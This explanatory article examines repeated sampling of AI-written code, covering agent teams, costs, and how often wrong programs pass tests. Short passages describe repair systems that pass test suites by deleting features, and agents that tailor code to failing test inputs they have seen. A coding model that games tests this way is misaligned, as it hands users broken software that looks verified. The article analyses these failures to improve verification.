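| Longest reasoning first | 277.36 |
| Largest groups first | 299.87 |
| At random | 300.10 |
| Groups that agreed most with the majority of outputs | 314.22 |
| Tournament between groups | 446.75 |

AlphaCode's rule of starting with the largest groups did no better than random choice here. On problems this hard, correct programs are rare, and the largest groups can consist of programs that share a mistake. Choosing the program with the longest reasoning, which resembles the rule OpenAI had used for o3, did even worse. Reasoning length did help GenCluster choose a representative within a group, so it was useful only after the programs had been grouped by their outputs.

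With 50 candidates per subtask instead of 5,000, GenCluster scored 332.27, so the extra candidates added about 114 points. Generating all the candidates took about 7.3 billion tokens, and the tournament took another 7.3 billion. OpenAI's own entry in 2025 scored 533.29, but Samadi and colleagues note that the company hasn't disclosed its method or how much computing it used. The results show that mass sampling can make up for some of a model's weakness, but they don't show that it takes less computing than using a stronger model.

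### Agents that share what they find

Independent agents can't build on each other's discoveries, so if one solves the first half of a problem and another could have solved the second half, both may still fail. In *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication*, Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) compared independent agents with teams that could exchange results while they worked. All members of a team used the same model and instructions. They wrote their findings to a shared log, and each was supposed to try a different approach until it saw a clearly better one.

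The main test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar grid games whose rules a player has to work out without instructions. Each game has several levels, so an agent can tell when it is making progress, although this is not a programming benchmark. Teams of three Claude Sonnet 4.6 agents solved 4.6% of the games on average, about the same as the best of 13 independent agents. Teams of five solved 8.0%, about the same as the best of 33. Without communication, it therefore took about four times as many agents to match a team of three and more than six times as many to match a team of five.

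Most of the gain came from a few games. The teams of five solved only four of the 25 games. In one of these, LP85, a single agent failed in all 64 trials, while a team of five succeeded in 65% of its trials. Matching that by independent sampling would have taken a very large number of agents, if it was possible at all.

Sharing can help so much because different agents may be fast at different stages of a task. Suppose one agent needs one hour for the first of two stages and five for the second, while another needs five hours and then one. Working separately, each takes six hours. If each shares its result as soon as it finishes a stage, they can complete the task in two hours.

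Park and colleagues generalise this in a simple model with m stages, where each agent takes a random time on each stage, averaging 1/λ. If k agents share every advance, they finish in m/(kλ) on average. With ten stages averaging one hour each, five agents sharing their advances would take two hours on average. The fastest of five independent agents would take between six and seven hours on average, because one agent has to be quick at nearly every stage.

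The model assumes that agents recognise progress, share it at no cost and continue to search independently. The experiments show what happens when those conditions don't hold:

- **Budget.** Teams did worse than independent agents early on, because coordination takes effort. On two games, Park and colleagues divided one agent's budget of moves among five communicating agents, and the team did worse than a single agent with the whole budget.
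- **Feedback.** On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of 89 command-line tasks, agents often can't tell whether a partial solution is good. Two independent agents solved 62.36% of the tasks between them, and two communicating agents solved 60.67%. The experiment was small, so the difference may be chance, but there was no sign of a benefit.
- **Variety.** If agents copy each other too readily, five of them may explore no more than two would.

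A team used nearly twice as many output tokens as the same number of independent agents. But to match the teams' results, independent agents would have needed 3.8 times as many tokens as a team of three, or 4.9 times as many as a team of five.

Communication also helped on a real programming task. Agents had three hours to improve a C++ program that packs irregular pieces into the smallest possible rectangle. With 60 agents in each group, the best of 20 teams of three scored 0.945, and the best agent working alone scored 0.883. In the winning team, one agent proposed placing pieces where they would touch as many occupied cells as possible, but its version was too slow to help. A second agent read the proposal and, without looking at the first agent's code, wrote a version that was fast enough. The third then extended the rule to the walls of the rectangle.

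But communication doesn't keep a search improving indefinitely. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) found that running four independent agents in parallel helped on three of four tasks. On one of them, an optimisation problem from a programming contest, it raised the average best score by 21%, but that score improved by only 1.2% over the second half of the budget. Communicating agents also levelled off if they kept their old sessions, and accumulating 30 more proposals per agent gained only 1.4%. On another task, a team whose agents periodically discarded their sessions finished 15% ahead of the independent agents.

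How agents communicate also affects their results. In *Ask on Demand* (2026), agents ask each other for specific information when they need it, and a small trained model selects which requests are worth making. On AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, this method beat independent agents in teams of five, seven and nine. The largest gain was 17.5 percentage points, with seven agents.

### What extra attempts cost

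In 2024, Brown and colleagues found that repeated attempts with a cheap model could solve more issues for less money than single attempts with a more expensive one. Five attempts per issue with DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 29.62% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 in total, while single attempts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.70% for $51. With 250 attempts per issue, DeepSeek solved 56%, but at the same price per attempt this would cost $540, fifty times as much for less than twice as many solved issues.

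Agents have become much better at this kind of task. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), the open-weight model GLM-5.3 resolved between 95.6% and 96.6% of 642 coding tasks with one patch per task, depending on the software that connected it to its tools. More attempts could raise that by at most about four points. GLM-5.3 resolved 43 or 44 of the benchmark's 51 hard tasks, so there is proportionally more room for improvement on those.

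Single attempts at bug fixing are still cheap. *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents* (2026) compares four agent configurations on 300 tasks. The cheapest cost about $0.10 per task and solved 65.67%, and the most accurate cost $0.52 and solved 76.67%. Five attempts with the cheapest would therefore cost about as much as one with the most accurate. Two attempts with the cheapest would probably solve fewer than the 88% expected if every task had the same 65.67% chance, because tasks vary in difficulty and the agent will probably fail many of the same ones again.

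Stopping bad attempts early can also save money. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) describes a method that predicts, before an agent's run has finished, whether it will succeed. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 bug-fixing tasks, the method matched the best existing method that chooses between attempts without running their code, using 15.3% of the tokens with one model and 74.2% with another.

Longer engineering tasks cost far more. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 models eight attempts at each of 26 tasks, such as speeding up a database or designing an aircraft. Time limits ranged from 4 to 18 hours. A score of 0% means no improvement on the starting solution, and 100% is an estimate of what current technology can achieve.

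| Model | Average score | Best-of-eight score | Cost of one attempt | Cost of eight attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 54.6% | 68.3% | $105 | $841 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 44.2% | 58.3% | $235 | $1,877 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 41.6% | 58.4% | $76 | $606 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 41.2% | 57.1% | $52 | $417 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 12.4% | 23.4% | $1.37 | $11 |

Repeated attempts help on tasks like these, even with the strongest models. For the seven best models, the best of eight attempts scored between 13.7 and 18.3 points above the average. A longer run can also help. Doubling the time limit raised the scores of Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol by 10 points across five tasks.

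The best-of-eight scores also rely on the hidden grader to choose the winner, and a user wouldn't have that grader. Cole and colleagues found that an agent choosing by the scores it could see during development kept only about half the gain. If that held for Opus 5.5, eight attempts would score about 50%. A single attempt with Fable 5.2 scores 54.6% on average and costs about a sixth as much.

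## What does passing the tests prove?

The computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra wrote in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970) that testing can reveal bugs but can never "show their absence". His example was a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit whole numbers in a computer at his university. Each multiplication took only tens of microseconds, but there were 2^54 possible multiplications (about 1.8 × 10^16), so trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years.

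The circuit would perform almost none of those multiplications in its lifetime, but nobody knew in advance which ones it would perform, so it had to get all of them right. Someone who just feeds in numbers and checks the results can test only a tiny sample, which may miss a whole class of multiplications that the circuit gets wrong.

The remark has exceptions. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* notes that a tester can prove a function correct by trying every input if the set of inputs is finite. A machine that does ten billion multiplications a second could now try every input to Dijkstra's circuit in three weeks, but it would need about 10^21 years to try every pair of 64-bit numbers. Most software accepts far more inputs than anyone can try, so passing a test suite is only evidence that a program is correct, and the strength of that evidence depends partly on where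 the program came from.

### The chance that a passing program is correct

Suppose that a share p of the candidate programs is correct and that every correct candidate passes the tests. A share f of the wrong candidates passes too. Among all candidates, a share p is then correct and passes, while a share (1 − p)f is wrong and passes. The chance that a passing program is correct is therefore:

p / (p + (1 − p)f)

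Here are three cases, each with a million candidates:

| Share of candidates correct (p) | Share of wrong ones that pass (f) | Correct programs that pass | Wrong programs that pass | Chance that a passing program is correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 9,900 | 50% |
| 0.001 | 0.01 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 0.001 | 0.0001 | 1,000 | about 100 | 91% |

The tests in the first two cases both reject 99% of wrong programs. The passing programs are much less trustworthy in the second case only because the generator wrote fewer correct ones. Passing multiplies the odds that a program is correct by 1/f, so tests with f = 0.01 raise odds of 1 to 999 to about 1 to 10. A passing program is probably correct only if f is less than roughly p, so harder tasks and weaker models need stricter tests.

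A large program needs stricter tests than a small one, because the errors that tests miss accumulate across its parts. For a program of 1,000 parts to have a 99% chance of being correct, each part needs a 99.999% chance. If a model writes a given part correctly one time in ten, the tests for that part must reject all but about one in 900,000 wrong versions.

Adding a second test suite can reduce f. If it catches 99% of the wrong programs that passed the first, the second case in the table becomes the third, and the chance that a passing program is correct rises from 9% to 91%. But if both suites miss the same mistakes, the second rejects no additional programs and the chance stays at 9%.

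Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, measured how much eight language models overlapped when judging answers to mathematics problems. A third of the 11,015 wrong answers were each accepted by at least six of the models. Replacing one judgement with a majority vote of nine, each from a randomly chosen judge, raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, a set of science questions, the same change cut that share by a quarter. The study tested judges rather than test suites, but it shows that extra checks can be nearly worthless or quite useful, depending on whether they make the same mistakes.

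The formula also assumes that the tests never reject a correct program. If they reject half of the correct ones, the chance in the first case falls from 50% to 34%, because fewer correct programs pass while the same number of wrong ones do.

The value of f depends on the model as well as the test suite. Iyengar found that wrong programs from stronger models pass the same tests more often than wrong programs from weaker ones. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found that the passing programs of weaker models are more likely to be wrong. Both findings can hold at once. Suppose a weak model has p = 0.1 and f = 0.02, and a strong one has p = 0.9 and f = 0.3. The strong model's wrong programs pass 15 times as often, but it writes so few of them that 97% of its passing programs are correct, compared with 85% for the weak model.

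### Drawing until something passes

The number of samples, k, doesn't appear in the formula. Suppose a system draws one candidate at a time and submits the first that passes. On each draw, it submits a correct program with probability p, submits a wrong one with probability (1 − p)f, and otherwise draws again. Rejected draws don't affect later ones, so the odds that the submitted program is correct are p to (1 − p)f, however many draws it took.

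More samples do make it likelier that the system has something to submit. Let s = p + (1 − p)f, the chance that a single draw passes. Iyengar's exact formula for the chance of submitting a correct program within k draws then becomes:

(p/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^k)

For the second case above, with p = 0.001 and f = 0.01, this gives:

| Samples allowed | Submits a correct program | Submits a wrong program | Submits nothing |
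|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 98.9% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 9.5% | 89.5% |
| 100 | 6.1% | 60.8% | 33.1% |
| 1,000 | 9.1% | 90.9% | 0.002% |

If a benchmark scored this system with the same tests the system used to filter its programs, pass@1,000 would be almost 100%, even though about ten in eleven submitted programs would be wrong.

An imperfect filter does less damage when there are few samples. Iyengar shows that the system's chance of submitting a correct program is at most kf lower than with a perfect filter. If f is 0.0001, a hundred samples can lose at most one percentage point. When k is large enough, the loss depends on the ceiling p/s, which drawing more samples cannot raise. Once a program has passed, more samples help only if the system has another way to compare passing programs. In Iyengar's simulations on programming-contest problems, stopping at the first accepted program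 gave about the same success rate as using the whole sample budget and took 5% to 25% less computing.

Across a set of different tasks, more sampling can make the accepted programs less reliable on average. Suppose half the tasks are easy, with p = 0.5, and half are hard, with p = 0.001, while f is 0.01 for both. With one sample per task, almost all the programs that pass come from the easy tasks, and 97% of all passing programs are correct. With unlimited samples, every hard task eventually yields a passing program, so hard tasks contribute half of the accepted programs. Only 9% of the programs from hard tasks are correct, which lowers the overall figure to 54%, even though the odds that a passing program is correct have not changed for any single task.

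Stroebl and colleagues observed this effect on short Python problems and asked how many samples a user should allow if wrong programs do harm. They scored a correct program as a gain of 1, a wrong program that passed the tests as a loss, and an unsolved task as 0, and they left out the cost of computing. With a loss of 4 per wrong program, the best limit was five samples or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models they plotted. With that loss, submitting a program raises the expected score only if it has more than an 80% chance of being correct. A short search solves many of the easy tasks and leaves most of the hard ones unanswered, which is better than answering them wrongly. For some models, though, the share of wrong programs rose slowly with more samples, and the best limit was much higher if the loss was small.

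The ceiling also limits how close a weak model can get to a stronger one by generating more programs. If 85% of its passing programs are correct, it can't match a model that is right 90% of the time on its first attempt, however many samples it draws. Stroebl and colleagues found that several weaker models couldn't match GPT-4o's first-attempt accuracy with any number of samples.

### A more optimistic result

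Learning theory, the mathematics of how machines generalise from examples, gives a more encouraging answer. Blumer and colleagues proved in *Occam's razor* (1987) that if a program can efficiently find a nearly minimal rule that fits any set of observations, it can also learn efficiently, meaning that its rules will probably be approximately right on new cases. The simplest version of the argument works for candidate programs too:

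1. Machines write N candidates. Someone then draws m test inputs at random from those the program will meet in real use.
2. Call a candidate bad if it fails on more than a share e of those inputs. It passes one test with probability below 1 − e, and all m tests with probability below (1 − e)^m.
3. There are at most N bad candidates. The chance that at least one of them passes everything is no more than the sum of their separate chances, which is at most N(1 − e)^m.

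Because (1 − e)^m is less than exp(−em), ln(N/r)/e tests are enough to keep that chance below r. For a 1% risk that any bad candidate gets through, the numbers are:

| Candidates | Tests if bad means failing on over 1% of inputs | Over 0.01% | Over 0.0001% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 461 | 46,100 | 4.6 million |
| 1 million | 1,840 | 184,000 | 18.4 million |
| 10^60 | 14,300 | 1.4 million | 143 million |

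A million candidates need only four times as many tests as one. Even 10^60 candidates, Davis's estimate for a 200-line program, need only about 31 times as many. Each tenfold increase in candidates adds the same number of tests, 230 in the 1% column, but cutting the tolerated failure rate to a tenth multiplies the number of tests by ten.

The length of the programs doesn't affect this. *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* (2010) points out that simplicity helps in these proofs only because there are few simple rules. An equally small set of complex rules gives the same guarantee. A language model's thousand-line program therefore needs no more tests than a ten-line one, provided both come from pools of the same size and the model hasn't seen the tests.

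The pool can even contain all 95^100 texts of 100 printable characters. By the same formula, 46,000 tests would be enough to screen them all at the 1% level. The bound would hold however the machines chose their program, even if they had seen the tests, because it covers every program they could have chosen. A program of 100 characters is too short to store 46,000 unrelated answers. For programs of 10,000 characters, this kind of guarantee takes about 4.6 million tests.

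A million candidates may need only 1,840 tests, even though a passing program may have only a 9% chance of being correct, because the two results use different standards. In the first formula, a correct program is right on every input, whereas the learning-theory bound allows a program to fail on up to 1% of them. A program that fails on one input in a thousand has a 16% chance of passing 1,840 tests. If the generator writes one correct program in a thousand and all the others have a fault of that size, less than 1% of the passing programs are entirely correct. Running one of the faulty programs a million times a day would produce about a thousand failures a day.

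The 1% risk also applies to the whole procedure, before anyone sees the results. If every candidate in the pool is bad, there is at least a 99% chance that the tests will correctly reject them all, but any program that does pass is certainly bad. Estimating the chance that a passing program is good therefore also requires knowing how often the generator writes good ones.

### What the bound assumes

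Tests have to resemble real use to predict how reliably a program will work. People who write tests usually choose inputs they have thought of, but users supply others. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, note that an operating system's reliability differs greatly from one site to another, and that test results from one environment can't be used to predict a program's reliability in a different one. Attackers make the problem worse, because even if a fault affects only one input in a billion, its rarity gives little protection against someone who is looking for that input.

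The tests must also be independent. A thousand small variations on one input may amount to little more than a single test, because a program that handles one of them correctly will probably handle the rest. Short tests can also miss faults in programs that keep information between runs. A server that gradually uses up its memory can pass 1,840 short tests, each from a fresh start, and then crash after a week of continuous work. Engineers still disagree about when software runs can be treated as independent trials. Daniels and Tudor (2022) called such modelling flawed, and Ladkin replied in *Evaluating Software Execution as a Bernoulli Process* (2022) that their examples didn't meet the conditions for using it.

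The guarantee requires that the generator has not seen the tests, unless the pool includes every program the machines could have written. Coding agents routinely break this condition by running the tests and reading the error messages before revising their code. If an agent learns only that its program failed, the guarantee weakens only slightly, because each new attempt counts as one more candidate. But if it learns which inputs failed and what the answers should have been, it can write a program to suit those inputs. Testing the finished program on a fresh set of tests restores the guarantee, and 461 tests are enough for a single candidate at the 1% level. If the program fails and the agent sees why, the next version needs another fresh set.

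Finally, the expected answers must be right. Sakakibara, in *Occam Algorithms for Learning from Noisy Examples*, writes that the learning-theory results depend strongly on error-free examples. If each expected answer has a one in a thousand chance of being wrong, a suite of 1,840 tests has only a 16% chance of containing no wrong answers. In the other 84% of cases, the filter rejects every correct program. The tester can accept programs that fail a few tests, but then some bad programs will pass too. For new software, someone also has to work out all 1,840 expected answers. If the same model writes both the program and the expected answers, it may make the same mistake in each.

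### Software that must almost never fail

Suppose one finished program passes all of m random tests. A program with failure rate r does this with probability (1 − r)^m, which is about 5% when r is 3/m, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 3/m is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate. If the program passes 3,000 tests out of 3,000, the bound is one failure in a thousand runs. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* explains that drug regulators rely on the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial.

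This is the learning-theory bound for one candidate and a 5% risk. If the program was chosen from a million candidates using those same tests, the 3 becomes about 17.

For much ordinary software, these numbers are manageable. A company that can accept one failure in 10,000 runs needs 30,000 good tests. But Littlewood and Strigini cite a requirement of 10^−9 failures an hour for critical aircraft systems. They don't consider this excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. By the 3/m rule, with hours in place of tests, showing that a system meets this requirement would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

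Butler and Finelli (1993) made a similar calculation at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a 10^−9 chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, or an average of one failure every 10^10 hours. Observing one failure would take about 1.14 million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000 at once. They added that these systems usually cost too much to test more than ten copies.

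They also considered whether a record of past repairs could replace some of the testing. Engineers can plot how the failure rate falls as they remove bugs, then extend the line to predict later rates. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. A flight-control program that runs ten times a second would need that chance to be about 3 × 10^−15. If the trend continued perfectly, reaching that level would take 23 repairs, and finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

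Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows down like this because bugs that cause frequent failures show up early. The remaining bugs rarely cause failures, so they are hard to find, and removing each one improves the program less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the bugs each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of execution. A repair can also introduce a new bug, and the only way they saw to gain confidence that it hadn't was to run the repaired program for a long time without a failure. An agent that fixes its own code has the same problem after every revision.

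Another approach is to run several versions of a program at once and take a majority vote. If three versions each fail on one input in a million, independently of one another, two or more fail together on only about three inputs in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than independent programs would have. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that one reason is that some inputs are harder than others, so even programmers who never communicate tend to make mistakes in the same places. Measuring how often the versions fail together is no easier than measuring the reliability of one program. Butler and Finelli give an example in which engineers could test for 100 years, see no joint failure, and conclude that the system was hundreds of times more reliable than it was.

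The exception is a system that receives inputs rarely in use but can be tested quickly. If it receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, Butler and Finelli's example needs 1.3 years of testing instead of a million years. At one input a month, it needs 16 days. The exception doesn't cover flight control, which receives ten or more inputs a second.

Littlewood and Strigini considered an observer who starts with no opinion about a program. After the program has run for t hours without a failure, the observer should give it an even chance of running for another t hours without one. To put the chance of a failure during a ten-hour flight at one in a billion, the observer would need to see about 10^10 hours without a failure, the same figure as Butler and Finelli's. Anyone that confident after a much shorter test must have been nearly convinced beforehand.

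A good record on earlier projects gives some reason to trust a new program, but less than one might expect. If a method of writing software has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, Littlewood and Strigini put the chance that it succeeds next time at (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes out of ten, that chance is 92%. This assumes the next project resembles the earlier ones, and software engineers have no accepted way to measure resemblance. A proof of correctness can add confidence without running the program for longer, but it applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may not match the real ones.

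Since then, computers have made it possible to run far more tests. By Butler and Finelli's formula, testing a million simulated copies at once would shorten the wait for a failure from 1.14 million years to 1.14 years. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, accept that simulation allows far more testing, but argue that other doubts then matter more, such as whether the testing equipment works properly and whether the expected answers are right. If there is a 1% chance that the simulator can't reproduce the conditions that cause a failure, running it a billion more times doesn't reduce that chance. They also reject the fixed limits that other writers have attributed to them, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They think the level of reliability anyone can establish depends on the system and on how much evidence people can feasibly collect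 about it.

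## How often do wrong programs pass the tests?

Whether a passing program is trustworthy depends heavily on f, the share of wrong candidates that pass. No formula gives f, so researchers have to measure it. They take programs that passed a test suite and check them again by running more tests or reading the code.

A published "false-positive rate" may be either f, the share of wrong programs that pass the tests, or the share of passing programs that are wrong. The second can be far higher than f if the generator rarely writes correct programs.

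### Repairs that delete code

Some of the earliest large measurements were made in automated program repair, years before language models could write useful code. GenProg, a well-known repair system, started with a faulty program that failed at least one test in its test suite. It generated patches (sets of code changes) by random mutation and accepted a patch if the changed program passed every test. Its developers reported that it had fixed 55 of 105 bugs in large C programs.

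Qi, Long and colleagues re-examined the patches from GenProg and two similar systems, RSRepair and AE, in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015). They also built their own system, Kali, for comparison.

| System | Bugs reported as fixed | Bugs with a patch that gives the right output on every test input | Bugs with a correct patch |
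|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 55 of 105 | 18 | 2 |
| RSRepair | 24 of 24 | 10 | 2 |
| AE | 54 of 105 | 27 | 3 |
| Kali | – | 27 | 3 |

When Qi and colleagues checked the outputs properly, 37 of GenProg's 55 fixes failed. Some of the original tests had checked only the exit code, the number a program returns when it stops, where 0 means no error. This meant a patched program could print the wrong output and still pass.

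GenProg had correctly repaired two of the remaining 18 bugs. Of the 110 GenProg patches that gave the right output on every test input, 104 were equivalent to a single deletion, such as cutting a block of code or returning early from a function. If a feature fails on one test input and no other test depends on it, removing the feature lets the program pass the whole suite. Some of these patches removed features that users would want, and some introduced new security holes.

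Kali could only remove functionality, by deleting a line or a block, forcing a condition to be always true or always false, or inserting an early return. It still did at least as well as the three more elaborate systems, both at passing the tests and at finding correct patches. For each of GenProg, AE and Kali, about nine in ten of the bugs with a passing patch had no correct patch.

When Qi and colleagues corrected the test scripts, added tests that exposed each wrong patch, and ran GenProg again on those bugs, it found no patches, correct or incorrect. One possible reason is that GenProg scored each candidate by the number of tests it passed. Most of the bugs made only one test fail, so a partial fix that still failed that test scored no higher than the unrepaired program. STOKE, by contrast, could measure partial progress by counting wrong output bits.

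Another possible reason is that GenProg could rarely have generated a correct patch. A later system, SPR, searched a set of candidates that included correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and GenProg could have generated only three of those patches. *An Analysis of the Search Spaces* (2016) found that the candidates available to GenProg, RSRepair and AE included many more wrong patches that pass the tests than correct ones. It also describes a trade-off for newer systems, in which a larger and richer set of candidates can make the correct patches harder to identify.

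Prophet, another system of that period, did better by using information that the tests didn't contain. It learned what successful human patches tend to look like and tried the most promising candidates first. According to Qi and colleagues, it correctly repaired 14 of the bugs. A language model contains far more information of this kind.

However, deleting code is still enough to pass some test suites in use today. *Reproducible Automated Program Repair Is Hard* (Krafczyk and Schmid, 2026) examined Defects4J, a popular collection of 835 bugs from 17 Java projects. For the 655 bugs that behaved consistently enough for repair experiments, the researchers deleted suspicious statements one at a time and ran the tests after each deletion. For 69 bugs, deleting one statement made every test pass. Programmers had fixed only ten of these bugs purely by deleting code, so the deletion was very likely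 wrong for the other 59 (9% of the 655).

In one of the 59, a Java library for command-line programs printed the name of an option's argument in angle brackets in its help messages, even when the name was empty. The programmer fixed this by checking for an empty name first. Deleting the statement that prints the name also passes the tests, because none of them checks that a non-empty name appears.

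The 9% is a share of bugs, so it doesn't measure how often a typical wrong patch would pass. It probably understates how many of the test suites have gaps, since Krafczyk and Schmid tried only deletions, and at most 300 per bug. The gaps affect published results. jGenProg, a Java version of GenProg, had a reported success rate of 13.7% on an earlier release of Defects4J. Leaving out the unreliable bugs and those that a wrong deletion can "fix" lowers the rate to 7.9%.

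Krafczyk and Schmid also found 23 bugs with flaky tests, which can pass on one run and fail on the next although the code hasn't changed. The test results for one bug looked reliable until the thirteenth run. Flaky tests are a particular problem for bulk generation. If a wrong program has a 1 in 20 chance of passing, about five of every hundred such programs will pass, and a search that stops at the first pass will probably submit one of them.

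### A second, larger set of tests

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan made the most direct measurement of how imperfect tests affect repeated sampling. They used two sets of short Python tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. HumanEval contains 164 problems that OpenAI wrote to evaluate Codex, and MBPP is a collection of basic programming exercises. In 2023, Liu and colleagues' EvalPlus project had added many more tests to each task, creating HumanEval+ and MBPP+.

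Stroebl and colleagues collected at least 200 programs per task from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP. They ran every program that passed the original tests on the extended tests, and counted it as correct if it passed those too. The extended tests may also miss errors, in which case the true share of wrong programs is higher than the reported share.

The share of a model's passing programs that were correct rose almost linearly with the model's accuracy on a single attempt, across several model families including Llama, GPT-4o and Cohere's Command models. Most of the effect came from tasks with poor tests. Fewer than 90% of the passing programs were correct on 70 of 150 HumanEval tasks and 128 of 321 MBPP tasks.

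When the researchers read ten of the false positives, they found ordinary programming mistakes:

- One task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. CodeGen-6B, a small early code model, also converted each number to a whole number, so 2.5 became 2. The original tests contained only whole numbers.
- Another task was to sort number words such as "three one four". A program by Code Llama 7B dropped repeated words, so it would turn "two one two" into "one two".
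- A third program gave the right answers but built a long string so slowly that it ran out of time on larger inputs.

Some of the failures were debatable. The tasks don't always specify what a function should do with an unusual input, such as an empty list, and the extended tests may accept only one of several reasonable answers.

The models were also instructed on naming variables, keeping lines short and adding comments. False positives, which failed the extended tests, followed these instructions less often than correct programs did. Poor style might therefore hint to a reviewer that a program is wrong, but checking style would be a poor substitute for a better test.

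### The ceiling for weaker models

Stroebl and colleagues could only estimate the ceilings that kept several weaker models below GPT-4o's first-attempt accuracy, and some estimates are rough. If a model never passes the tests on a task, there is no evidence of how often its passing programs for that task would be correct. Command Light, one of the weakest models, had no passing program for many HumanEval tasks even after 1,000 samples each. The researchers therefore calculated a range by assuming first that all passing programs on such tasks would be correct, and then that none would be.

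A ceiling also depends on the test suite. If the tests rejected every wrong program, a weak model could match GPT-4o on any task it had some chance of solving, though it might need an enormous number of samples.

### Why wrong programs accumulate

More attempts produce more passing programs from hard tasks, which lowers the average reliability. To see how quickly, suppose again that f = 0.01 and half the tasks are easy, with p = 0.5, but the hard tasks are harder than before, with p = 0.0001. The system submits the first passing program for each task.

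| Attempts allowed per task | Tasks with a correct submission | Tasks with a wrong submission | Tasks with no submission | Share of submissions that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.0% | 0.7% | 74.2% | 97% |
| 10 | 49.5% | 5.3% | 45.2% | 90% |
| 100 | 49.8% | 32.1% | 18.1% | 61% |
| 1,000 | 50.0% | 50.0% | almost none | 50% |

Ten attempts solve nearly all the easy tasks. Going from ten attempts to a thousand raises correct submissions by half a percentage point and wrong ones by about 45 points. On a hard task, a wrong program that passes the tests is about a hundred times as likely as a correct one, so the search almost always finds a wrong one first.

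If a wrong submission does four times as much harm as a correct one does good, the best limit in this example is four attempts. Similarly, Stroebl and colleagues found that the best limit for Llama and Code Llama models at that ratio was five or fewer. To find it, they shuffled each model's 200 samples per HumanEval task, recorded what a system would have submitted under every limit from 1 to 200, and repeated this 1,000 times.

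Their explanation is that tasks fall mostly into two groups, easy and hard, and that each rejected program is evidence that the task is hard. They built a simple model of this using measurements from Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. About 58% of the tasks were easy, with an average success rate of 87% per sample, and the other 42% were hard, with an average of 13%. The tests accepted a quarter of the wrong programs, so f was 25%, far higher than the 1% in the example above.

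With those figures, one rejection raises the chance that the task is hard from 42% to 83%, and a second raises it to 97%. The reliability of the next passing program falls accordingly:

| Attempt on which the first program passes | Chance that the program is correct |
|---|---|
| First | 84% |
| Second | 58% |
| Third | 42% |

If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, a third attempt is more likely to hurt than help, so the system should stop after two. If a wrong program does twice as much harm, the system should stop after one. If it does ten times as much, the calculated best limit is zero for almost all the models in the study, meaning that nobody should use them for such a task with these tests.

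The Code Llama and Command families were the models with much higher limits when errors carried a small penalty. As attempts increased, the share of their submissions that were wrong rose far more slowly than it did for Llama 3.1 70B, and the researchers could not explain the difference.

### How far the results extend

Stroebl and colleagues presented the study at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, in 2026, but the models it tested date from 2024 or earlier. Current models can solve most problems of this size on the first attempt, which leaves few wrong programs for the tests to accept. The study's numerical limits, such as five attempts, are therefore a poor guide to using a 2026 model. The reasoning behind them still applies when the model can rarely solve some of the tasks and the tests sometimes accept wrong answers.

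The researchers name several other limitations. They tested only short programming tasks, and different prompts might have changed the rate of false positives. Some models may have seen the original tests during training, which could have taught them to pass those tests in particular. The researchers didn't try letting a model revise a program after it had passed, or deliberately making the samples more varied. They also assumed that the tests never reject a correct program.

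The study also doesn't establish how much harm a wrong program does in practice. A bug in a script that someone will run once and check by eye may do almost none, but a bug that lets attackers into a payment system may cost far more than a correct program would have earned. In that case, even a small chance of error can make another attempt not worthwhile.

False positives can also harm a model during training. Developers often train models on programs that passed a set of tests, or reward a model whenever its program passes. If wrong programs pass the tests, the model learns from those too.

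### Adding tests to contest problems

Chambon, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization*, faced this problem when they wanted to train models to write faster programs. They started from the contest problems that DeepMind had collected for AlphaCode. The collection includes programs that people had submitted to the contests, with labels showing which were correct. Running the incorrect ones against the tests therefore gives a direct estimate of f. (The 4% that AlphaCode's developers found when they checked 50 accepted programs by hand is a share of passing programs, so the two figures aren't comparable.)

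To strengthen the tests, Chambon and colleagues had a language model write small programs that generate random inputs for each problem. The model didn't supply the expected outputs. Those came from correct human submissions, and the researchers kept a set of 15 inputs only if at least two submissions gave identical outputs on all of them. They then compared the old and new tests on 257 problems:

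| | Original tests | Original and generated tests |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong submissions that pass, average over problems | 8.27% | 2.11% |
| Wrong submissions that pass, median problem | 0.60% | 0.00% |
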